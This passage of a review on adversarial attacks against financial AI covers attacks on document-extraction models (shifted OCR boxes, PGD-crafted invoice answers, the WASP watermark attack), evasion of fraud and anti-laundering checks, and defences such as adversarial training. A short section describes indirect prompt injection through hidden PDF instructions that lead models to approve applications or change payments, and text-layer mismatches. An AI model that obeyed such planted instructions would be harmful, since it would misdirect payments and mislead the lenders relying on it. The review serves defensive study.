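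Having the model read one of the amounts from a close crop can help, depending on which amount is cropped. On the same 243 checks, GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 5.3% and Claude for 5.8% when they read both amounts from the full image. Reading the digits from a close crop and the words from the full image lowered the rates to 0.4% and 1.6%, while doing the reverse raised them to 16.0% and 15.2%.

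## Attacks on models that extract information from documents

An extraction model has to find many kinds of information, such as the net pay on a payslip or the total and payee on an invoice. It has to do this on pages with unfamiliar layouts, whereas the amount on a check is always in roughly the same place.

Developers build extraction models in two main ways. In the older design, OCR software returns each word on the page with its bounding box, the rectangle around it. A second model then labels the text using the words, their positions and often the page image. For example, it might label 2,140 as the net pay because the number is to the right of the words "Net pay". In the newer design, a vision-language model takes an image of the page and a question, and writes an answer without a separate OCR step. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal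 Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nguyen Tien and Le write that the OCR-based design remains dominant because its results are easier to trace. The boxes show an auditor where on the page each value came from.

If a lender's software extracts a net pay of 3,140 instead of 2,140, the credit model will underestimate the risk of default. If software extracts the wrong total or payee from an invoice, the company pays the wrong amount or the wrong recipient. Pintore and colleagues point out that such errors can now lead directly to a loss, because new payment protocols let AI agents start transactions themselves.

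Both designs make mistakes even without an attacker. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 750 synthetic checks. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.994 for the amount when a Microsoft OCR service supplied the text, and 0.963 when it worked from the image alone. GPT-5 had the best overall score of the commercial systems, but it extracted all four fields (payee, amount, date and bank) correctly from only 41.7% of the checks. Dates were the hardest field to extract. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports that when something covers part of a value, a model may confidently invent the rest instead of leaving the field empty.

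### Moving the text boxes

Nguyen Tien and Le attacked the OCR-based design by altering the OCR output passed to the extraction model. They limited how far a bounding box could move by requiring an overlap of at least 0.6 with the original, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a box 100 pixels wide reaches this limit when it moves 25 pixels sideways, because the shared part is 75 pixels wide and the two boxes together span 125.

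The attack moved the boxes either at random or with PGD. The gradient for PGD came from a small network trained to predict the boxes from the extraction model's internal representation of the text. PGD took ten steps and kept the most harmful box positions within the limit. Some versions of the attack also moved the pixels inside each box, added an effect such as blur, or replaced a tenth of the characters at random.

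The table shows how many points each combination lowered the F1 score of LayoutLMv3, a widely used model of this type. The FUNSD dataset contains scanned forms, and SROIE contains shop receipts. Each box in this test surrounded a whole line of text.

| What changed | Forms, random shifts | Forms, PGD | Receipts, random shifts | Receipts, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.9 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
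| Boxes and pixels | 16.2 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Boxes and pixels, with an added effect | 17.8 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Characters | 7.3 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Boxes and characters | 16.6 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 26.1 |
| Boxes, pixels and characters | 28.9 | 29.2 | 23.4 | 28.2 |

PGD caused the largest drop, 29.18 points on the forms, but random shifts caused a drop of 28.91, so an attacker could do almost all of that damage without any knowledge of the model. PGD had a larger advantage over random shifts when the boxes could move only slightly. With a minimum overlap of 0.9, it lowered the score on the forms by 6.5 points, compared with 0.5 for random shifts.

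The two collections are also vulnerable to different changes. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) describes FUNSD as testing associations that depend on layout, such as which answer belongs to which question. SROIE has only four fields (company, date, address and total), and changed characters in addresses and numbers can do a lot of harm. This fits the results in the table, where moving the boxes mattered more on the forms and changing the characters mattered more on the receipts.

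Nguyen Tien and Le then tested the altered forms on other models. The full combination lowered LayoutLMv2's score by 55.5 points and GeoLayoutLM's by 53.6, but random shifts alone lowered them by 40.8 and 49.1. The changes optimised for LayoutLMv3 therefore added only about 15 and 4.5 points to these losses. ERNIE-Layout lost less than seven points. GPT-4.1 mini, which received the text and boxes without the image, lost 3.4 points on the forms and 6.8 on the receipts.

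The main objection to this experiment is that a customer has no access to the boxes, because the lender's OCR software computes them after the customer uploads an image. To move them, an attacker would have to get into the lender's systems between the OCR step and the extraction model, and someone with that access could simply overwrite the net pay. Moving the pixels as well is closer to what a customer could do, but the researchers passed the altered data straight to the extraction model without running OCR on the altered page. Their results are more useful as a measure of how much OCR errors harm extraction. They did not test any defences or attack the Amazon, Microsoft and Google document services they mention as examples of the design.

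A customer can instead try to make the OCR software misread the image. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* did this to Tesseract and showed that the errors could make a model that classifies the extracted text put a document in any category the attacker chose. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) disguised the changes as a watermark. This attack required full access to the OCR model, although some of the altered images also worked on Tesseract.

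### Choosing the answer to a question about an invoice

In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore and colleagues attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that read the page image directly. They used 1,000 real invoices with five questions each. The attacker had full access to the model and knew the exact question, as might happen if a company's software used the same question for every invoice.

The attack uses PGD to change the pixels until the model gives the attacker's answer. These models write an answer piece by piece, each time choosing the next piece with the highest score. On Donut, the usual training loss stopped improving before the attack succeeded, so the researchers replaced it with the gap between the highest score and the score of the piece the attacker wants. If "4" has the highest score, 6.0, and the attacker's "7" has a score of 4.1, the loss is 1.9. Once "7" has the highest score,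 the loss for that piece is zero, and the attack concentrates on the pieces that are still wrong.

When the attack could change the whole page, it produced exactly the chosen answer almost 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255 for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. In another test, the attack could change only a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side, but pixel values there could change by up to 96. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on Pix2Struct, but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

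The chosen answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry", not amounts. Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to any text, including an amount of money, but they report no test of this. "No Answer" would probably send the invoice to an employee, while a plausible wrong total might go straight to payment. Both models also read the invoices poorly without an attack, scoring 51% and 41% on a similarity scale where 100% is a perfect answer.

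Changing several answers at once was much harder. Success on Donut fell almost to zero when the attack targeted two questions, while on Pix2Struct it declined more gradually. This could help a company that extracts the line items and tax as well as the total, because an attacker would have to change several values consistently. A company that extracts only the total lacks this protection, and the other answers on the page would not reveal the attack, since it left most of them unchanged. The paper tested no defences.

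### Changing the strokes of a watermark

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, attacked two newer and much larger open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. Their attack, WASP, starts with an ordinary visible watermark, the word "confidential" repeated diagonally in grey. The strokes cover about 8% of the page, and WASP changes only the shade of the pixels within them.

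The attacker doesn't need to know the questions but needs full access to the part of the model that processes the image. This part converts the page into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small area. WASP compares each token from the altered page with the corresponding one from the clean page using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The goal is to reduce this similarity to zero across the page, so that the model has no usable representation of what is printed there.

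A simple average over all the tokens can hide a failure. Suppose 90 background tokens have an average similarity of 0.1, while the ten tokens that cover the net pay still have 0.8. The average is 0.17, so the attack looks nearly finished although the model can probably still read the number. WASP therefore averages within each region first and combines the regional averages s with the formula

loss = (1/β) · log( mean of exp(β · s) ), with β = 10.

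For the two regions in the example, the loss is 0.73, close to the similarity of the region that has changed least, so lowering it now depends almost entirely on disrupting the net pay. Compared with a simple average, this loss raised the success rate by 9.2 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.2 on InternVL2.5. The gain may have been smaller on InternVL2.5 because its regions were square tiles that mix text with background.

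The test used 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. The success rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly on the clean page but wrongly, or not at all, on the altered one.

| Page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Watermark with random changes | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| WASP | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The random changes were about as large as WASP's and affected the same strokes, so neither the watermark nor the size of the changes can explain the damage. The watermark doesn't have to cover the text. In a smaller test, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL with watermarks placed mainly in the background. On InternVL2.5, moving the watermark away from the text lowered success from 64% to 22%, possibly because that model processes the page in separate tiles.

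People could still read the altered pages. Fifteen volunteers judged all of the original text legible in 97.9% of ratings for pages altered to attack Qwen2.5-VL and 97.6% for those altered to attack InternVL2.5, compared with 98.4% for pages with ordinary watermarks. But the researchers did not ask whether the watermark looked suspicious, which would matter more to a loan reviewer.

WASP also doesn't let an attacker choose the model's wrong answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL answered 100,000,000 pounds where the page showed 26,761. An applicant who wants a slightly higher income on file would gain little from an error like that. The two papers show that an attacker can choose the answer on small, older models and disrupt newer ones. Neither shows that an attacker can make a newer model report a chosen income or total.

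### From layout errors to missing text

Some systems process documents in steps, and an error in an early step can ruin the later ones. MinerU2.5, an open model that converts documents to text, first finds the text blocks, tables and formulas on the page, then cuts out and reads each one. Han and colleagues used WASP to attack the first step and measured errors in the final text on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Across 1,651 pages, the error was 0.06 with an ordinary watermark and 0.84 with WASP.

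To find out where the damage occurred, they swapped the two steps between clean and attacked versions of 200 pages.

| Blocks located on | Text read from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | Attacked page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Attacked page | 0.072 |
| Attacked page | Clean page | 0.843 |

The model could read the attacked text almost perfectly if given the text's location. But on 37 of the 200 pages, the first step found no blocks, and the average share of the content it located fell from 90% to 41%.

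A partial result could be more dangerous than an empty one, which a lender would easily notice. Software that skips one block of a bank statement might miss the applicant's existing loan repayments, but an attacker using WASP can't choose which block disappears.

### Transfer, resizing and commercial services

An attacker without access to the target would have to rely on transfer. Han and colleagues tested their altered pages on other models, using 200 pages and 894 questions.

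| Watermark made for | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Smaller InternVL model | 12% | 50% |
| LLaVA, Mistral version | LLaVA, Vicuna version | 24% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Smaller Qwen model | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9% | 12% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 11% |

The attack transferred well only between some closely related models. A lender that uses a publicly available model, or a version of one, may still be vulnerable, because an attacker can download a closely related model and use it to prepare the page. Preparing one page took an average of about 17 minutes for Qwen2.5-VL and eight for InternVL2.5.

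The only defence Han and colleagues tested was shrinking the page. Limiting its longer side to 1,280 pixels cut the attack's success on Qwen2.5-VL from 98% to 17%, compared with 9% for an ordinary watermark at that size. Redesigning the attack to work at several sizes raised success on the shrunken pages to 33%. Shrinking was much less effective on InternVL2.5, where success fell from 72% to 49% and the redesigned attack brought it back to 64%. The researchers conclude that resizing alone is not enough. This is clearly right for InternVL2.5, but on Qwen2.5-VL resizing removed most of the attack's effect even after the redesign.

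Neither *Counterfeit Answers* nor the WASP paper attacked a commercial service, and Sun and colleagues leave such services to future work. Their attack on DeepSeek-OCR failed in its main test, but on one demonstration page it sent the model into a loop and increased the output from 7,775 to 27,411 characters.

Other kinds of image attack do transfer to commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on several public image models to make one picture resemble another. The altered pictures misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models, with success rates from 22% to 100% in tests that involved misidentifying people and evading content filters. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate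 of 66.7% on five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

WASP's poor transfer therefore doesn't mean that a bank can assume a closed model is safe. But making a model mistake one person for another changes what the whole picture appears to show. Making it misread one digit of an income, while its reading of the rest of the payslip stays the same, requires more precision, so success at the first task doesn't establish that the second would work.

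### Hidden instructions and mismatched text

A document can also contain instructions for a language model, such as to approve an application or change a payment, and the model may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection. The model reads the text correctly but treats part of it as a command, unlike in the attacks above, where altered pixels make it misread the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) studies instructions that a person looking at the page can't see. The risk is greatest when the model can act on what it reads, for example by making payments. Defences include filters that look for instructions and limits on what the model may do. In Ma, Li and colleagues' *AutoDojo* (2026), one filter stopped every standard attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise them.

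A PDF stores how a page looks separately from the information software uses to extract its text, and the two can disagree. This mismatch can mislead a model even if the file contains no instructions to the model and no altered pixels. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 kinds of mismatch and tested them on seven commercial language-model services that accept PDFs. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. Vulnerability depended mainly on the text-extraction software, so the same model could receive different text through a web page than through a programming interface.

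Reading an image of the page avoids many of these mismatches, as it does with look-alike characters in names. However, one service appeared to do this only for short PDFs and switch to text extraction for longer ones. Reading an image also leaves the model open to attacks that alter pixels. Liu and Ming suggest checking that the extracted text matches the visible page, which would reveal a mismatch whether or not the document contains instructions.

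## Whether criminals use these attacks

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far. Criminals also get past banks' checks, but that alone doesn't show that they use adversarial examples, because they can do it in several ways:

- Optimising: the attacker works out which change to an input will mislead a model, using the model's gradient, its outputs or a surrogate.
- Probing: the attacker learns a system's limits by trial and error, for instance by lowering an amount after each refusal.
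- Forging: the attacker makes a false document or identity.

Strictly speaking, only optimisation produces adversarial examples, but criminals can find the same inputs by probing, without any mathematics. Suppose a bank's model blocks a €1,500 transfer to a new recipient but would accept €990. A program with a good surrogate model could calculate that amount, and a thief might guess it after having €1,500 and €1,200 refused.

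A model may process a forgery without making a mistake. If a forged payslip shows a net pay of 3,140 and the lender's software extracts 3,140, the software has read the page correctly. Forgery overlaps with adversarial optimisation when a forger tests a fake against a detection model and keeps adjusting it until it passes.

### Learning the limits by trial and error

The rapid retries in Antom's payment histories are a clear record of probing. Lunghi and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which a fraudster compromises many cards and sacrifices some of them to learn which transactions the model classifies as genuine. They present this as something fraudsters may attempt and cite no recorded case. In ordinary card testing, thieves instead make small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work, so they learn more from an approval about the card than about the model.

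Money launderers have a simpler target, because many AML systems still raise alerts when a transaction reaches a fixed amount. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long split larger sums to stay below this public limit, a practice called smurfing or structuring. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a laundering ring whose teams deposited just under $10,000 at a time at several bank branches. Banks keep their own thresholds secret, but an insider can leak them. VinciWorks' *When it’s your employee who knows where the AML loopholes are* describes an indicted employee whose alleged scheme depended on knowing how the controls worked.

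Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested whether launderers knew the secret thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. They reasoned that a launderer who knows a threshold will stay just below it, because much smaller transactions mean more work for the same money. The bank would then see too many transactions just below the threshold and too few just above it. The test has four steps:

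1. Sort the transactions into bins by size, on a logarithmic scale, with the threshold at the boundary between two bins.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bins further away, and use it to estimate how many transactions the bins near the threshold would hold if nobody knew about it.
3. Add the surplus below the threshold to the shortfall above it. If n is the observed share of transactions in a bin and n̂ the expected share, the result is ζ = Σ(n − n̂) below the threshold + Σ(n̂ − n) above it.
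4. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and take the 5th percentile as a lower limit. A lower limit above zero signals smurfing.

For example, if the curve predicts 8% of transactions in the bin below and 7% in the bin above, but the bank observes 8.6% and 6.7%, ζ is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 percentage points.

The researchers applied the test to about 50,000 transactions of one type (A) and 250,000 of another (B), nearly all from 2019. They keep the types and thresholds secret. The table shows ζ in percentage points, with the lower limit in brackets. Each version of the test used one bin below the threshold.

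| Bins above the threshold | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 (−1.25) | 0.12 (−0.01) |
| 2 | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |
| 3 | – | −0.46 (−0.83) |

No lower limit is above zero, so the test found no evidence of smurfing. To see how little smurfing the test could detect, Jensen and colleagues simulated similar data and split some transactions above the threshold into smaller ones below it. When they split 0.5% of all transactions, every version of the test detected it. When they split 0.1%, two of the three versions for type B detected it, but neither of the two versions for type A did.

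The test was probably less sensitive on the real data, especially for type A. The simulated amounts followed an ideal bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and ζ for type A with two bins was −0.46 without smurfing. On the real data it was −3.22, so the curve probably fitted less well. Splitting 0.5% of the simulated transactions raised ζ by only about 1.5 points, and an error as large as the one in the real data could hide that increase. The type B results are closer to zero, so the test would probably have detected smurfing at 0.5% there, but perhaps not at 0.1%. Even 0.1% would be about 250 large transactions a year, which could be enough for one careful gang.

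The bank later dropped the type A threshold, which allowed a second check. Launderers who knew the threshold should have started making larger transactions once it was gone. Transaction sizes in the month before the change did not differ significantly from those in the same period a year later (p = 0.26), but launderers may not have known that the bank had dropped the threshold.

Jensen and colleagues assumed that launderers who know a threshold stay just below it, but they did not test this, and a cautious launderer might stay far below it. They also write that the result cannot prove that the bank's controls work. The result covers two fixed thresholds at one bank, which also uses other rules and models that can flag smaller transactions. A machine-learning model has no single amount for launderers to stay below, so the result provides little evidence about whether anyone has learned to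 evade one.

### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that criminals seldom need optimised attacks because simpler tricks work. Their evidence concerns spam and phishing, not payments. The researchers come from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their 2023 conference slides, they report finding no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

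The researchers then examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate the websites of real companies. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 inputs and sent them to analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once: 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped images, and 16 left the name out. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used such tricks for decades to defeat OCR.

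The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss very successful attacks, which would make the detector confident that a page was harmless and keep an analyst from looking at it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't be sure how the 100 pages were made, since only the attacker could confirm it. In their slides, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

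They also argue that layered defences make these attacks harder. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. Blocked spammers normally can't tell which layer stopped them, and the first layer stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. A bank that combines rules, a fraud score and investigators creates similar difficulties for an attacker.

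The number of queries an attack uses can be a misleading measure of the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners used only 320 queries, but the work took two people 42 days. They had planned to build a surrogate model but relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. One person finished alone in 12 days with 608 queries, and another team used 9,982, apparently by automating the work.

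*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) interprets the same phishing data differently, as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques based on expertise instead of gradients. It also describes over 9,000 websites as having evaded the detector, although the original study reports only that the detector was uncertain about them. Much of the disagreement is over whether a blurred logo counts as an adversarial example. It does under the broad definition, which requires only a deliberate change that misleads a model.

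For finance, it is also too narrow to ask only whether attackers compute gradients, because searches such as MOEVA optimise an input without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one at each step.

### Cheaper tools and leaked data

The cost argument dates from 2022, and some of the costs have since fallen. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than the optimisation. AI agents can now write and test much of the code for such a tool, so a criminal group may no longer need a specialist.

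An agent still needs something to optimise against. Leaked bank data could serve this purpose, as old data did in the experiment on bank transfers. Without such data, the group would have to learn from refused payments, and would still have to pay for the stolen cards it used.

Cheaper AI also lowers the cost of other crimes, and a criminal will choose whichever method is cheapest overall. Drawing on the security firm ReliaQuest's work on incidents and dark-web forums, Jia reports in *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* that criminals mostly add AI to existing methods to save time and make the results more convincing. This suggests that cheap AI has so far helped phishing and identity fraud more than attacks on models. That could change if banks became much better at stopping the simpler methods.

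### Forged documents and identities

Forgery is much better documented. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* describes a case in India in which two brothers allegedly found other people's identity documents online and altered them with AI editing apps. According to the police, they took out more than 70 loans worth over 10 million rupees from online lenders that did not check identity in person. The case came to light when a man in Delhi found unfamiliar loans on his credit record.

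Surveys of borrowers are harder to interpret. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,018 Australians, 18% of whom said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home-loan application. Bank statements were the most common type, and 6% said they had produced payslips or other proof of income. The headline overstates the finding, because the survey did not separate people who falsified information from those who used AI to prepare truthful documents.

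In *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, Tchetchenian (2026) reports a similar warning about Australian mortgage applications. Experian sells fraud-prevention services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The warning also doesn't show how many forgeries lenders miss.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international AML standards, studied the current and potential risks of forged faces and identities in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026), criminals are using deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people) to get past biometric and other identity checks. They also combine real and invented details into synthetic identities that can open accounts.

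A deepfake that fools a face-matching model causes a misclassification, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than a forged payslip is. But it usually works by resembling the right person, so it might fool a human too. The altered documents in the research experiments, by contrast, mislead the model while a person still sees the original content.

### Why the lack of public cases is weak evidence

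No bank, regulator or police force appears to have publicly confirmed that criminals used a gradient-based attack on a financial model. Zeng and colleagues' *When AI Meets Wall Street* lists seventeen types of attack on financial AI, but it draws them from research papers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, even against systems in use.

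*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim, so it adds no independent evidence.

The absence of known cases is limited evidence that criminals don't use these attacks, because banks can't easily recognise them. When an attack on fraud screening succeeds, the bank records a normal payment. If the cardholder complains, the bank relabels the payment as fraud, but the label doesn't show how the thief chose the amount or the time. Successful laundering often has no victim to complain, and a loan obtained with an altered application may later look like an ordinary default. Banks also have little reason to publish what they discover, since the details could embarrass them and help other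 criminals.

The absence of public cases is better evidence against widespread use of optimised attacks than against occasional use. Suppose, to use invented rates, that banks discover half of all such attacks, recognise the method in a tenth of those, and publish a tenth of the cases they recognise. Each attack then has a 0.5% chance of becoming public. If there had been 100 independent attacks, the chance that none became public would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With 1,000 attacks, it would be below 1%. If banks almost never recognise the method, the absence of public cases is weak evidence against either level of use.

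Jia's findings are more useful here because research on criminal forums doesn't depend on banks recognising or disclosing an attack. But the findings can't rule out attacks by a skilled group that keeps its methods secret.

Lunghi and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the threat can harm banks in two ways. A bank may underestimate the threat and have no defence when an effective attack appears, or overestimate it and accept a less accurate model for the extra protection, which raises more false alarms and misses more ordinary frauds every day.

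## Training models to resist altered inputs

A bank can make a model harder to fool by training it on attacked records with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. This helped the sequence, graph and page-image models described earlier, at least against attacks like those in their training. Payment and loan records are harder to defend this way because they must satisfy rules and banks often score them with tree ensembles.

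The aim is to find model parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the most harmful change the attacker can make:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training record, yᵢ is its correct label, δ is a change to the record, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents training. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) describes finding the true maximum as probably intractable for neural networks. Training therefore relies on methods such as PGD, which find a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one.

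In this example, a logistic model scores transfers using three features, each on a scale where 0 is average. A thief who has taken over an account can change a transfer's amount and timing by up to 0.5 each, but not the bank's risk rating for the account. The table shows one fraudulent transfer going through a training step.

| Feature | Weight | Original transfer | Altered transfer | Weight after the step |
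|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.823 |
| Time since last payment | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.400 |
| Account's risk rating | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.018 |
| Constant | −0.6 | – | – | −0.555 |

The attack lowers the amount and lengthens the wait, which cuts the fraud score from 0.69 to 0.55. If the bank stops transfers that score above 0.6, the altered transfer gets through. Training then changes each weight by the product of three numbers: a small constant (here 0.1), the gap between the correct score of 1 and the model's 0.55, and the altered value of the feature. The weight on the amount rises by 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.0225.

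With the new weights, the altered transfer scores 0.57, still too low to stop it, so training needs many such steps. Training repeats the attack before each step because the most harmful change depends on the current weights. Genuine payments in the training data keep the model from raising every score.

### Matching the real attacker

If the attack ignored the mutability mask, it would also lower the risk rating by 0.5, to −0.1. The score would fall to 0.43, and the training step would lower the weight on the rating to 0.994 instead of raising it to 1.018. Over many steps, the model would learn to rely less on the one feature that the thief can't change. Similarly, the graph models trained against an unrestricted launderer lost more of their ordinary performance than those trained against a realistic one.

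Training against too weak an attacker is also a mistake. Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist attackers with a given dollar budget. When the bank guessed the budget correctly, an attacker could profit only by spending more than that amount. But a model trained for a budget of $10 let an attacker who could spend $1,000 make high profits.

They also trained models against attackers who want a minimum profit, whatever they have to spend. This lowered attackers' success rate and profit on both the online payments and consumer loans from the lender Home Credit. On the loans, though, models trained for profit margins below 500,000 did not fully stop attackers who wanted larger margins.

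### FraudBench's comparison of defences

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences with an undefended neural network:

- Adversarial training used records altered by CAPGD, with the same budget of 0.1 as in the test.
- Clipping cut any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit.
- The ensemble was the same three-model average as in the Square Attack tests.

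The table shows PR-AUC under attack, except in the first column of figures. The attacks on the first three datasets obeyed the repair rules and the mask (protocol C2). The card data have no rules to enforce.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
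| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Card fraud | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training made a large difference only on Lending Club, where the attack had done the most damage. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller, at 0.041 and 0.076. Both exceeded the standard deviations across the three runs, which were at most 0.033 and 0.052, but three runs are too few to measure such gains precisely. The card results are weak evidence because the test sets contained so few frauds.

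On Lending Club, the trained network did slightly better under attack than the undefended network did without one. An attack shouldn't improve a model's ranking, so the trained network presumably ranks ordinary loans at least as well as altered ones, and the defence appears not to have worsened its ranking of ordinary loans. But the training may have hidden the gradient without removing the weakness. Andriushchenko and Hein warn that attacks without gradients often break defences of this kind. FraudBench ran Square Attack, which needs no gradient, only on undefended models, so its results can't show whether that happened here.

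Clipping was unlikely to help, because the attack moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. A value that rises from 1.0 to 1.1 is still well below the limit of three standard deviations, so clipping does not undo the change. But it reduces an amount six standard deviations above the mean to three, so the model can no longer distinguish a very large payment from a fairly large one. This may explain why clipping made the results on Sparkov so much worse.

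The ensemble matched the undefended network on Lending Club and did far worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Its score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is below both the 0.035 expected from a random ranking and the 0.063 it scored under Square Attack with no rules enforced, even though C2 gives the attacker less freedom. Averaging several models therefore does not remove the need to test them, though the exact figure of 0.030 should be read with some caution.

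### Differences between network designs

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 versions of five neural network designs on five datasets, including the Lending Club loans. It used the CAA attack and again counted invalid records as failures. The table shows the share of bad loans that each network recognised.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
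|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the five networks perform almost equally well until someone attacks them. Adversarial training made two of the weakest networks the most robust and barely helped VIME. After the same training, STG and TabNet failed to recognise most or all of the bad loans, even without an attack. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in all cases, but it made STG, which had been robust with ordinary training, much weaker.

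These percentages cover only bad loans, so they don't measure how many good borrowers a network refuses. TabTransformer's rise from 69.5% to 73.9% without an attack might partly come from refusing more applicants in general.

Testing with attacks that ignored the rules for valid records was a poor way to choose a network. With ordinary training, a network's resistance to these attacks was unrelated to its resistance to attacks that obeyed the rules. Even after adversarial training with added synthetic data, the two kinds of resistance rose together for only three of the five designs.

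The synthetic data came from six methods. Five were generative models trained to imitate the real records, and the sixth, Cutmix, combined random halves of two real records with the same label. Adversarial training worked better with some kind of synthetic data than without it in 16 of 20 combinations of design and dataset. Three of the four exceptions were versions of TabNet, including the one for Lending Club. No method was best for every design, but Cutmix was best in seven of the 20 combinations, so a more elaborate generator isn't necessarily better.

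### Finding the weak points of a tree ensemble

Suppose a model has a single split and flags every payment of 500 or more. It flags a fraudulent payment of 505 and would still flag it at 504 or 501. Because these small changes don't affect the score, the gradient is zero, and PGD can't use it to find that a payment of 495 would pass. The gradient of an ensemble with thousands of splits is also zero at almost every point.

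Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, solve this by searching for the smallest successful change exactly. They describe the trees as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

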